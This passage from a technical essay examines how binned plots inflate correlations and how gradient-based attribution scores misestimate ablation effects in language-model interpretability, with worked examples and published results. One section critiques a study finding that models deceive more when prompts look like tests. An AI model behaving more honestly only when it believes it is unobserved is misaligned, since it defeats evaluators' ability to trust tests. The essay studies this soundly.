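where e is the part of the effect that the score doesn't predict, also with variance 1. Averaging over the n items in a bin gives

ȳ = r·x̄ + √(1 − r²)·ē

The items in a bin have similar scores, so x̄ varies between bins almost as much as x varies between items. Let s² be the variance of these mean scores. For ten equal-count bins of normally distributed scores, s² is about 0.96. The unpredicted parts, in contrast, have nothing to do with the sorting and largely cancel out, which leaves ē with a variance of only 1/n. The covariance of x̄ and ȳ is therefore r·s², and the variance of ȳ is r²s² + (1 − r²)/n. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

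r_bin ≈ r·s / √(r²s² + (1 − r²)/n)

With r = 0.2 and ten bins of 1,000 items, the numerator is 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196 and the denominator is √(0.0384 + 0.00096) = 0.198. The binned means therefore have a correlation of about 0.99, although the score explains only 4% of the variance across individual items. The next table gives r_bin for ten bins of other sizes.

| Item-level r | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
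|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The number of items per bin affects r_bin more than the underlying correlation does. When each bin holds 10,000 items, r_bin is nearly the same for a score that explains 0.25% of the variance as for one that explains 25%. If the total is fixed at 10,000 items and r = 0.2, r_bin is about 0.90 with 100 bins and 0.99 with ten. With two bins it is always 1 or −1, because any two points lie on a line.

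If the data in this example are normally distributed, the component with the higher score in a random pair has the larger effect 56% of the time. This rises to only 69% when one component comes from the top bin and the other from the bottom bin. That may be enough to tell whether high-scoring features matter more on average, but it is poor support for naming one feature as the cause of a refusal.

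### Robinson's census result

Sociologists met the same problem long before interpretability researchers. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) compared correlations at three levels of aggregation in the 1930 US census, using people aged 10 and over.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
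| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For states and regions, the correlation is between percentages of the population. In the first row, the correlation is inflated, as expected from the formula, and the inflation grows with the size of the groups. In the second row, the sign reverses: foreign-born people were more often illiterate than native-born people, but regions with a higher percentage of foreign-born people tended to have less illiteracy. This can happen if immigrants settled mainly where the rest of the population was more literate. Assuming that a correlation between groups also holds for individuals is now called the *ecological fallacy*.

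Robinson also gave an equation that links the levels. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, writes it in this form:

r = η_x·η_y·r_bin + √[(1 − η_x²)(1 − η_y²)]·r_within

η_x² and η_y² are the shares of the variance of x and y that lie between bins, and r_within is the correlation that remains after subtracting each bin's means. In the example with nine components, 90% of the variance in the scores lies between bins, but only 4.5% of the variance in the effects does, and r_within is −0.145. The equation gives 0.202 × 1 + 0.309 × (−0.145) = 0.157, the item-level r from before. The perfect correlation between bins contributes only 0.202 because so little of the variance in the effects lies between bins.

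Binning by score is less likely than grouping by region to reverse the sign of a relation. Slopes follow a similar rule, in which the item-level slope is η_x² times the slope through the binned means plus (1 − η_x²) times the slope within bins. With ten bins of normally distributed scores, η_x² is 0.96, so the slope through the binned means gets nearly all the weight. A reversal like Robinson's would need a steep opposite slope within the bins. Regions aren't formed by sorting people on the variable being studied, so they can leave much more of its variance within groups. Researchers who average by layer, prompt category or model are grouping as Robinson did, and they run the same risk of a reversed sign.

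The slope is therefore a better number to take from a binned plot than the correlation. In the example with 10,000 items, the slope is still 0.2 in rescaled units, however straight the line looks. Many plots make the slope look steeper by fitting the vertical axis tightly around the binned means. In that example the means run from −0.35 to 0.35, while individual effects commonly lie between −2 and 2.

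### Rank tests over bins

Some papers compute Spearman's ρ over the bins, or point out that each bin has a higher mean effect than the one before. If score and effect are unrelated, the means of K equal-sized bins are equally likely to fall in any order. The chance that they rise at every step is 1/K!, which is 1 in 6 for three bins, 1 in 120 for five and 1 in 3,628,800 for ten.

A perfect rise over ten bins is thus very strong evidence that some trend exists, at least if the items are independent, but it does not measure how strong the trend is. With r = 0.2 and 1,000 items per bin, all ten means come out in perfect order about half the time. With 10,000 items per bin, this happens more than 99.9% of the time. The extra data makes a ρ of 1 over the bins almost certain, but the score is no better at predicting the effect of any one component.

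### Bin edges and sparse bins

Bins can have equal counts or equal widths, and the choice matters most when scores are very unevenly distributed. The attribution scores of Rios-Sialer and colleagues cluster near zero but reach about 1.2. Bins with a width of 0.12 would put at least half of the components, and probably nearly all, into one or two bins next to zero, while the bins at the far end might hold a handful each.

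Sparse end bins have noisy means, and their position gives them the most influence on a fitted line. The standard error of a mean is half the items' standard deviation for four items, but only 3% of it for 1,000. An upward jump in the highest bin may be due to a single component. Weighting each bin by its number of items when calculating the correlation reduces this influence. Robinson weighted the regions by population, but this made almost no difference (0.946 against 0.944) because all nine were large.

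Equal-count bins avoid sparse ends but can cover very unequal ranges of scores. The middle half of these scores fell within 0.0003 of zero, so with ten such bins, at least four would lie entirely within that range, while the top one would stretch from near zero to 1.2. A plot that spaces the dots evenly by bin number makes the bins look equally wide. Where a few components have most of the influence, the researcher can bin most of the data and plot the components in the tail individually.

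Researchers can also choose the number of bins after seeing the plot. Suppose that score and effect are unrelated and that a researcher tries three, four and five bins, then publishes whichever plot has means that rise from each bin to the next. The chance of finding at least one such plot is between 17% and 22%, but a reader who sees only the five-bin plot would put the chance of such a rise below 1%. Cattaneo and colleagues criticise the habit of always using 10 or 20 bins and derive a rule that picks the number from the data. Too few bins blur the shape of the curve and too many make each mean noisy, so their rule minimises the combined error. A fixed rule also prevents researchers from choosing the number of bins that makes the plot look smooth.

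Huang proves that if someone can form three or more groups after seeing both variables, with no limits on how the groups are drawn, the correlation of the group means can take any value from −1 to 1, as long as the data are continuous and not exactly linear. In a simulated map with an item-level correlation of 0.35, grouping the same 400 small areas into 20 connected zones in different ways gave correlations from −0.95 to 1.00. Cutting a list sorted by score allows far less freedom, but a researcher who merges bins or drops outliers based on the effects has started to group on both variables.

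### How readers see binned charts

Binning also changes what people conclude from a chart. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) showed 136 online participants the same 100 data points, with a correlation of 0.6, in several formats. Participants rated their agreement with a causal statement from 0 to 100, for instance that students would have higher grades if they ate breakfast more often. Average agreement was 76.6 for a two-group bar chart and 67.3 for a scatter plot.

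Those two charts differ in both grouping and drawing style, so a second experiment with 129 participants varied each factor separately. The axes were labeled only X and Y, and the instructions explained that the charts showed binned data.

| Bins | Agreement that X and Y are correlated | Agreement that X causes Y | Causal rating, dots only | Causal rating, lines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 94.4 |
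| 8 | 92.3 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 84.9 |
| 16 | 69.8 | 63.7 | 76.4 | 54.1 |

The correlation ratings may have dropped partly because participants read the charts accurately, since averages scatter more when each covers fewer items. That wouldn't justify the drop in the causal ratings, because regrouping data adds no evidence about causes. The effect also depended on the drawing style. With lines, the causal ratings fell by 40 points from two bins to 16, while with dots they didn't differ significantly across the three levels. Joining a few binned means with a line therefore seems the riskiest format. The participants were members of the public, and researchers may read such charts more carefully.

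A comparison of two bins can have a causal meaning when the horizontal axis is an exposure, such as a dose. Lee, Hubbard and Schuler (2026) show in *Bridging Binarization* that it estimates the difference between two hypothetical policies, one that keeps everyone above the cutoff and one that keeps everyone below it, where each policy preserves the relative frequency of the doses it permits. This holds only if the analysis adjusts for every confounder and people of every kind can be found on both sides of the cutoff.

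Even then, the result depends on the mix of doses in each bin. Suppose doses 1, 2 and 3 lead to outcomes of 0, 3 and 6, and the cutoff lies between 1 and 2. If dose 3 is twice as common as dose 2, the upper bin averages 5. If dose 2 is twice as common, it averages 4. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different gaps between "high activation" and "low activation" only because their prompts differ.

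### Rising averages over items that fall

An average curve can rise at every step even if no individual curve does. The table below gives invented effects for three components at four steering strengths.

| Component | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each component jumps by 5 at one step and falls by 1 at the other two. Because the jumps come at different strengths, the average is a straight line that matches none of the components.

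*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) contains a milder version of this. The study trained 45 small language models on speech addressed to children, in nine combinations of model size and training length. Each test prompt introduced two objects, such as a ball and a cup, and then named one of them zero to three more times. Cacioli measured how much more probable the named object was than the other as the next word. Each combination had 25 curves, one for each of five noun pairs in each of five training runs.

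| Model and training | Average slope | Curves that rise at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 5 epochs | 0.576 | 25 of 25 |
| Medium, 20 epochs | 0.896 | 15 of 25 |
| Large, 5 epochs | 1.159 | 20 of 25 |
| Large, 20 epochs | 1.067 | 12 of 25 |

The slope was positive and the trend statistically significant in all nine combinations. The large model after 20 epochs (passes through the training text) had almost twice the average slope of the small model after five, but only 12 of its 25 curves rose at every step. That is still far more than the roughly one curve expected by chance, since four unrelated values rise in perfect order 1 time in 24. More repetition therefore favours the named word in general, but for a given noun pair one more repetition may well lower that word's advantage. Counting only curves that rise at every step also excludes those with even a tiny dip, which probably matters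 for the models trained for 20 epochs, whose average curves flatten as repetitions increase.

Testing each curve separately reveals such differences. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) does this for steering at ten assigned strengths. A curve passes only if its own ρ is at least 0.95, which allows at most four swaps between neighbouring points. On a humanities task, the eight curves for one method of choosing where to steer had a mean ρ of 0.94, but three of them failed.

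### Two published plots

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) asks whether language models behave better when a prompt looks less like a test. The researchers started with 371 role-playing scenarios, many of which invite the model to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each one seven times to sound more natural, and they kept the version that a probe rated as most like real use. Other models judged whether each answer was honest, deceptive or a refusal. For six models, the researchers plotted the gain in probe score against the rate at which deceptive answers became honest answers or refusals. The curves rise for several of the larger models, and the researchers conclude that gains in probe score predict better behaviour.

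The bins in this plot overlap. Each contains all items with a gain at or above a threshold, and the thresholds run from 0.01 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01, so an item with a gain of 0.08 counts seven times. This makes a smooth rise much more likely by chance. Each step to a higher threshold removes the items just below it, and the curve rises if the removed items had a lower rate than those that remain. If gain and behaviour are unrelated, each of the six steps is roughly an independent coin flip, so the chance that the curve rises at every step is about 1 in 64. With seven separate bins, it would be 1 in 5,040. These figures apply to plain rates, but the published plot shows weighted rates, which are intended to correct for the different bin sizes and whose height is harder to interpret.

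The bins on the right also probably contain few items. The average gain was 0.017, and no item had a negative gain, because the researchers kept the original prompt whenever no rewrite scored higher. So at most 24% of the items (0.017/0.07), or 90 of 371, can have gained 0.07 or more. The true number is probably much smaller, because reaching that limit would require all the other items to have gained nothing. If it were 20, a rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

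In describing the plot, the researchers give no bin counts, intervals or item-level correlation. A more direct test would be to correlate the gain with whether each initially deceptive answer changed, separately for each model. The curve for GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest model, is flat, which suggests that the method doesn't make every curve rise. But that model's rate of deception barely changed overall, so there was little improvement to spread across the bins. The plot is weak evidence that the probe predicts which answers will change. The study's main result, an average fall of 25 percentage points in deception after rewriting, comes from comparing the two sets of prompts and doesn't depend on the plot.

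A different difficulty arises when the vertical axis shows a property that only groups have. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted 100,000 passages into bins by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For each bin they computed the *dispersion*, the average distance between the model's final-layer vectors for pairs of passages. Dispersion fell steadily as perplexity rose. A single passage has no dispersion, so the relation can't be plotted for individual passages unless someone defines a score for them.

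Li and colleagues nevertheless propose using dispersion to rank examples by difficulty. To support this, they drew sets of 100 questions in which the model had answered 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% correctly, and found that dispersion rose with the share of correct answers. The design ensures that this curve is smooth. If f is the share of correct answers, the expected dispersion is approximately

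f²·D_cc + 2f(1 − f)·D_ci + (1 − f)²·D_ii

where the three D terms are the average distances between two correctly answered questions, between one of each kind and between two incorrectly answered ones. The 11 points on the curve thus reflect only three underlying numbers, plus sampling noise. They show that correctly answered questions are more spread out as a group, which could help someone compare two large batches of unlabelled questions. Finding the individual questions that a model will get wrong is a harder task, and the curve doesn't test it.

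### What binned plots do well, and what to print beside them

Binned plots show the shape of a relation, which a single correlation coefficient cannot. Suppose components with scores in the top 20% have an effect of exactly 1 and the rest have none. If the scores are normally distributed, r is 0.70. A noisy straight line can have the same r, but ten bins distinguish the two cases, because the first gives eight dots at 0 and two at 1, while the second gives dots that rise steadily. In the first case, a researcher can ignore every component below the cutoff. Binned plots also show plateaus and relations that fall and then rise. Cattaneo and colleagues provide confidence bands for the whole curve and formal tests of whether it is linear or monotone. They also warn that subtracting the influence of other variables before binning, a common adjustment, can distort the curve.

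Four additions would let a reader judge the strength of the relation as well as its shape. The values below are for the earlier example, with r = 0.2 and ten bins of 1,000 items. Values on the effect's scale are in standard deviations of the effect.

| Addition | Value in the example | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Item-level correlation | 0.20 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.22) | How well the score predicts single effects |
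| Number of items in each bin | 1,000 | Whether any dot rests on a few items |
| 95% interval for each binned mean | ±0.06 | How precisely the plot locates the average |
| Range of the middle 95% of items in each bin | ±1.9 | How far single items lie from the average |

The last two are easy to confuse, because both appear as vertical bars around a dot. The interval for the mean shrinks as the bin grows, but the range of the items does not, so here the range is about 32 times as wide as the interval. A paper that draws only the interval makes a weak relation look both smooth and tight. With a few thousand items or fewer, the researcher can draw all the points faintly behind the binned means.

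When items fall into natural groups, the relation between groups and the relation within them need separate plots. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), which compares what language models report about themselves with how they behave, plots both for 11 models. One set of plots has a single dot per model, at its average self-report and average behaviour. The other set subtracts each model's averages to show how its behaviour shifts with its self-report, with roughly 300 to 600 dots per plot.

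## Saturation and curvature: when scores miss or reverse large effects

A gradient gives the rate of change at a single point, but ablation and patching usually make large changes, and the rate may become completely different along the way. A gradient-based score can therefore be close to zero, or have the wrong sign, for a component with one of the largest effects in the model. Binning or averaging the data points doesn't fix this, because the error is in the scores.

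### A worked example

Suppose five components have activations x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each adds 1 − e^(−x) to the output. Each unit of activation adds less than the one before, a levelling-off called *saturation*. Setting a component to zero lowers the output by 1 − e^(−x). The gradient is e^(−x), so gradient times activation, the usual estimate of that drop, is x·e^(−x).

| x | Gradient | Score (gradient × activation) | Ablation effect (drop in output) |
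|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.271 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.149 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.073 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.034 | 0.993 |

The effect rises with x while the score falls, so ρ is −1. The score for x = 5 is too low by a factor of 29. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the general problem that when the gradient is close to zero at the current activation, the score is small however much the activation matters.

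The result changes if the researcher instead starts with the component at zero and restores its activation to x. The effect is the same size as before, but the gradient at zero is 1 for every component, so the estimate is x. The correlation between these estimates and the effects is ρ = 1 and r = 0.89. The estimates rank the components correctly but are too high, by a factor of 5 for x = 5.

Saturation in the output is the only reason r is below 1 here. It bends the line of points, which lowers Pearson's r, but it doesn't change their order, so Spearman's ρ is unaffected. With ten components, x = 1 to 10, r falls to 0.72 and ρ stays at 1.

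### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an even simpler case. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is exactly zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, multiplies the average gradient along the path by the distance from the baseline. For the five components and a baseline of zero, this gives

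x · ∫₀¹ e^(−αx) dα = 1 − e^(−x)

which is exactly the ablation effect.

In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over a few points, so the result depends on where the points lie. The next table shows the results of splitting the path from 0 to x into five equal parts and taking one gradient in each, either at the end nearer to x or at the midpoint.

| x | Ablation effect | Gradients at the ends | Gradients in the middle |
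|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.571 | 0.631 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.703 | 0.859 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.693 | 0.936 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.641 | 0.956 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.578 | 0.953 |
| ρ with the effect | | 0 | 0.9 |

Integrated gradients becomes exact as the number of gradients grows, but with only five gradients, all at the ends of the path, the correlation between its scores and the intervention effects is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues used 20 to 300 gradient calls per input, but studies of circuits (the parts of a model that carry out one task) often use about five.

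The exact result also requires moving one component at a time. Zhang and Wang calculate that taking ten steps for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B would require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Circuit methods therefore usually move all components together, but the resulting scores don't measure each component's separate effect. Suppose the output is the smaller of two activations, u = 1 and v = 3. Setting either to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), u is always the smaller, so integrated gradients assigns 1 to u and 0 to v. The scores must add up to the total change in the output, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. That total is 1, but the separate effects add up to 2, so taking more steps can't make the scores match the effects.

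### Logits, probabilities and KL divergence

Researchers can add or remove saturation by choosing a different output measure. Suppose a model can give only two answers and prefers the right one by a logit difference of 6. The right answer then has a probability p of 0.998. The gradient of p with respect to the logit difference is p(1 − p), or 0.0025, and the gradient of log p is 1 − p, which is almost the same here. The table shows the effects of removing a component that contributes 3 or 8 to the logit difference.

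| Drop in logit difference | Estimated drop in p | Actual drop in p | Estimated drop in log p | Actual drop in log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| 8 | 0.020 | 0.878 | 0.020 | 2.124 |

If the component acts linearly on the logits, an estimate in logits would be exact in both rows. Probability is flat at both ends of its range, while log-probability is flat only near p = 1.

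Within a single prompt, switching between these three measures can't change ρ in the two-answer case, because the switch multiplies every component's score by the same number (by the chain rule) and preserves the order of the effects. It can change r, because it compresses large effects differently from small ones. Across prompts, it can change ρ too. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference has a score of 0.5 in probability when the total logit difference is 0, and a score of 0.005 when the total is 6. The scores differ by a factor of about 100, but the actual drops in probability (0.381 and 0.016) differ by a factor of about 25. Averaging over prompts in probability units therefore gives little weight to the prompts on which the model is confident.

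Zhang and Wang compared output measures on 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model. The typical error of attribution patching was 33% for the raw logit, 39% for the logit difference, and 41% for both probability and log-probability. The confidence intervals overlap, so the choice of measure seems to matter only moderately for small changes to single neurons.

KL divergence causes a more serious problem. It measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved from the original, so it is zero for the unmodified model and can never be negative. The divergence is therefore at its minimum for the unmodified model, where every gradient is zero. Attribution patching gives every component a score of exactly zero, and neither correlation coefficient is defined. In the two-answer example, cutting a logit difference of 2 to 1 produces a KL divergence of 0.067,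 but attribution patching estimates 0.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* avoids KL's zero gradient by using measures such as the logit difference. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients to edges, taking gradients on blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, where the KL gradient isn't zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) recommends KL for this purpose partly because researchers often judge the finished circuit by KL as well. Using KL for both makes good agreement more likely, but that agreement is specific to KL. A KL score also doesn't show whether a component supports the right answer or suppresses it.

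### Edge attribution patching

Syed and colleagues found the weak correlation in 2023 (R² = 0.27 across edges) in a small model that completes Python function documentation. To find out why it was weak, they took the edge with the most extreme score and gradually moved its activation from the clean value to the corrupted one. The logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off. Attribution patching extends the initial slope all the way to the corrupted value, so it greatly overstated the effect. The other outlying edges behaved the same way. The worked example shows a similar error when the researcher starts from zero, where the estimate for x = 5 is 5 but the effect is 0.993.

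Despite this, edge attribution patching was better than ACDC, an earlier method based on actual patching, at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand in two of three tasks. Choosing edges for a circuit requires only that the important ones score above most of the others, which can happen even when the scores estimate effect sizes poorly. Syed and colleagues recommend using the scores, which take little compute, to discard most edges and then patching the rest. Patching corrects overstated scores, but an edge whose score is close to zero because of saturation is discarded before it can be patched.

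### Flat stretches on the integration path

Integrated gradients was meant to solve saturation, but its path can run through regions where the output barely changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured this in three image classifiers, using 2,500 images for each (*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, 2020). They split every path at the point where 90% of the output's total change had occurred, and computed the attributions for the two parts separately.

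| Model | Share of the path before the split | Size of second part's attributions relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.7 |

The second part covers only 10% of the change in the output, yet its attributions are larger. This is possible because completeness limits only their sum. If the output is u − v and both activations rise together from 0 to 1, the output stays at 0, but u gets an attribution of 1 and v gets −1. In Inception-v3, the final attributions resembled the second part (cosine similarity 0.88) more than the first (0.63). When Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in order of attribution, the first part alone gave a better ranking than the full path in all three models.

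*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) keeps the full path but weights each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point. This removes the influence of the flat stretches, but the scores no longer exactly match the effect. In the worked example, the weighted scores would be 0.43 for x = 1 and 2.50 for x = 5. They are in the right order, but the largest is about 2.5 times too high.

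In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found flat stretches in language models too. They used the *indirect object task*, in which a model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In one example, Amy and Laura have a snack, Laura decides to give it away, and the model should answer "Amy". For one edge in GPT-2 Small, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path, so much of a five-step computation contributes almost nothing.

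Their method bends the path by moving the activation, at each step, in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards the output for the corrupted activation. They then kept the best-scoring 2.5% of edges (about 800), corrupted all the others and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The second task is to continue a range of years with a later year.

| Method | Performance kept, indirect object | Performance kept, years | Time, indirect object |
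|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The gain on the indirect object task is large, but it is for a whole set of edges. It doesn't establish that the scores are closer to the effects of single edges, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient on the bent path by the straight-line change in activation, so the scores no longer have to add up to the change in the output. If a path in the worked example spent all its steps in the steep region between 0 and 1, the same calculation would give 5 × 0.63 = 3.16 for x = 5, more than three times the effect, because the average would leave out the flat region.

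### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the gradient instead of the path. Its method, relevance patching, uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method, to treat some parts of the network as constants during the backward pass. For example, the activation function GELU multiplies a neuron's input z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. An ordinary gradient includes the change in that factor. Relevance patching holds the factor constant, along with attention weights and the scaling factors in normalisation layers. It takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

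In effect, the GELU rule replaces the slope at the current point with the slope of the line from zero to that point. In the worked example, that slope is (1 − e^(−x))/x, and multiplying it by x gives 1 − e^(−x), so the estimate is exact for all five components. But the advantage depends on the intervention. If a patch moves the activation only from 5 to 4, the output falls by 0.012. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 0.007, while the line from zero gives 0.199.

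Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested attribution patching and relevance patching on the indirect object task in eight models. They used 100 prompt pairs that differed only in which name was the subject and which was the indirect object, and measured the output as a logit difference. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching improved most on attribution patching for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

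This gap may be a different size on other tasks, since all the prompts came from three sentence templates. In the moral-judgement study by Im and colleagues, relevance patching had a much lower rank correlation with ablation effects than integrated gradients did. Holding the right factors constant evidently helps in some settings, but the rules don't provide an estimate of their error.

### The second-order error and the reliability score

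Zhang and Wang derive such an estimate from the next term of the Taylor expansion. In the notation from before, the error of attribution patching is

Δ − Δ̂ = ½δᵀHδ + Φ

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of M, and Φ is a remainder. If the curvature doesn't change too abruptly along the patch, Φ is at most proportional to the cube of the size of δ. For small changes, ½δᵀHδ is therefore the main error. Computing it doesn't require the whole table. A second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly, and the full calculation took about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

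Dividing this term by the original estimate gives the *reliability score*:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A value well below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate, while a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the worked example, the score is ½x²e^(−x) / (x·e^(−x)) = x/2, so it rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and correctly ranks the estimates from best to worst. But it understates the error of the worst estimate. At x = 5, the score is 2.5, while the actual error is 28 times the estimate, because a Taylor expansion at a flat point contains little information about a steep region far away.

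On 3,600 pairs of components and prompts in Pythia-410M, the reliability score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the actual relative error. The threshold Zhang and Wang suggest, 0.3, flagged 40% of the pairs and caught 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged pairs had such errors. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged pairs had errors above 50%, compared with 16% of all pairs. The score is thus more useful for identifying estimates to trust than for identifying bad ones. It worked much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, for which even a tiny error is large in relative terms.

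### Local and network curvature

Some earlier corrections were based only on the component itself, on the assumption that estimates are unreliable when a neuron's activation function f is strongly curved. Zhang and Wang found almost no relation between the curvature of f and the curvature of the whole network's response (r = 0.04). The network's curvature was also 2 to 66 times as large, depending on the model. Correcting the estimates with ½f″(z)δ², where z is the neuron's input, gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

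The chain rule explains why f″ is such a poor guide. Treating M as a function of the neuron's output f(z),

d²M/dz² = M″·f′(z)² + M′·f″(z)

The first term comes from the layers after the neuron and doesn't involve f″. In the worked example, the component's activation is linear and all the curvature comes from later layers. The second term contains f″ multiplied by M′, the neuron's influence on the output. Two neurons with the same local curvature can therefore have very different errors.

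Zhang and Wang conclude that the response of later layers is the main source of error, but their own measurements for MLP neurons partly contradict this. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% when they patched neurons before the activation function but only 4% when they patched them after it. The later layers are the same in both cases, so most of the difference must come from the activation function. The correlation of 0.04 is good evidence against using f″ alone, but it only weakly supports the claim that the neuron's own nonlinearity is unimportant.

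### Correcting the estimate in several steps

Adding ½δᵀHδ to the original estimate corrects it to second order. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each. In theory, the remaining error shrinks as 1/K². The table applies this to the worked example, moving from x to zero.

| x | Ablation effect | Original estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
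|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.368 | 0.552 | 0.628 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.271 | 0.541 | 0.844 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.149 | 0.373 | 0.902 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.897 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.118 | 0.867 |
| ρ with the effect | | −1 | −1 | 0.6 |

The one-step correction improves every estimate but leaves their order completely reversed. If the calculation starts from zero instead, the correction can give the estimate the wrong sign. For x = 5, the original estimate is 5 and the correction is −12.5, so the corrected estimate is −7.5, while the actual effect is 0.993.

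Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on 14 combinations of model and task. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of all effects. In the factual task, the model predicts the next word of a factual statement.

| Model and task | Original estimate | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
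| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too expensive |

In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot badly, but five steps brought the error below its original level. Zhang and Wang compared the five-step correction with integrated gradients on nine tasks, using equal compute. The two were statistically tied on seven tasks, and the five-step correction was better on the other two.

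The results for the factual task are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang applied integrated gradients to one head at a time, which should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but errors of around 40% remained after ten steps. The response may have sharp bends that ten steps miss. That explanation fits less well for Pythia-410M on the indirect object task, where the error rose from 17.3% with ten steps to 18.5% with 35. Some of the remaining error may therefore come from a mismatch between how they computed the gradients and applied the patches, which better handling of curvature would not fix.

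The one-step correction can also misstate the effect of patching a single head if researchers compute it for all heads at once, as Zhang and Wang describe, because each head's correction then includes its interactions with the others. For example, if the output is u·v and both activations start at 0, patching either one alone to 1 changes nothing, but a joint calculation would assign a correction of 0.5 to each.

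### Errors that correlations don't register

Head L4H11 in GPT-2 detects repeated words. Actual patching measured its effect on the indirect object task as 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who examined only the top 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score of 1.32 was far above the threshold, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

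Kendall's τ over all 144 heads barely changed, from 0.568 to 0.567, because most of them are unimportant. Pearson's r was equally uninformative for about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features in one layer of the same model, because it was already 0.9996 before the correction reduced the average error by 86%.

A follow-up to this work, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors of many components share the same sign. Adding one constant to every estimate corrects much of this but leaves r and ρ unchanged, so the shared error shows up in neither coefficient. To find the constant, Zhang and colleagues patched a small sample of neurons with scores from across the whole range and took the median error. They used the remaining computing time to patch the highest-scoring neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%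 compared with using the same computing time only on high-scoring neurons.

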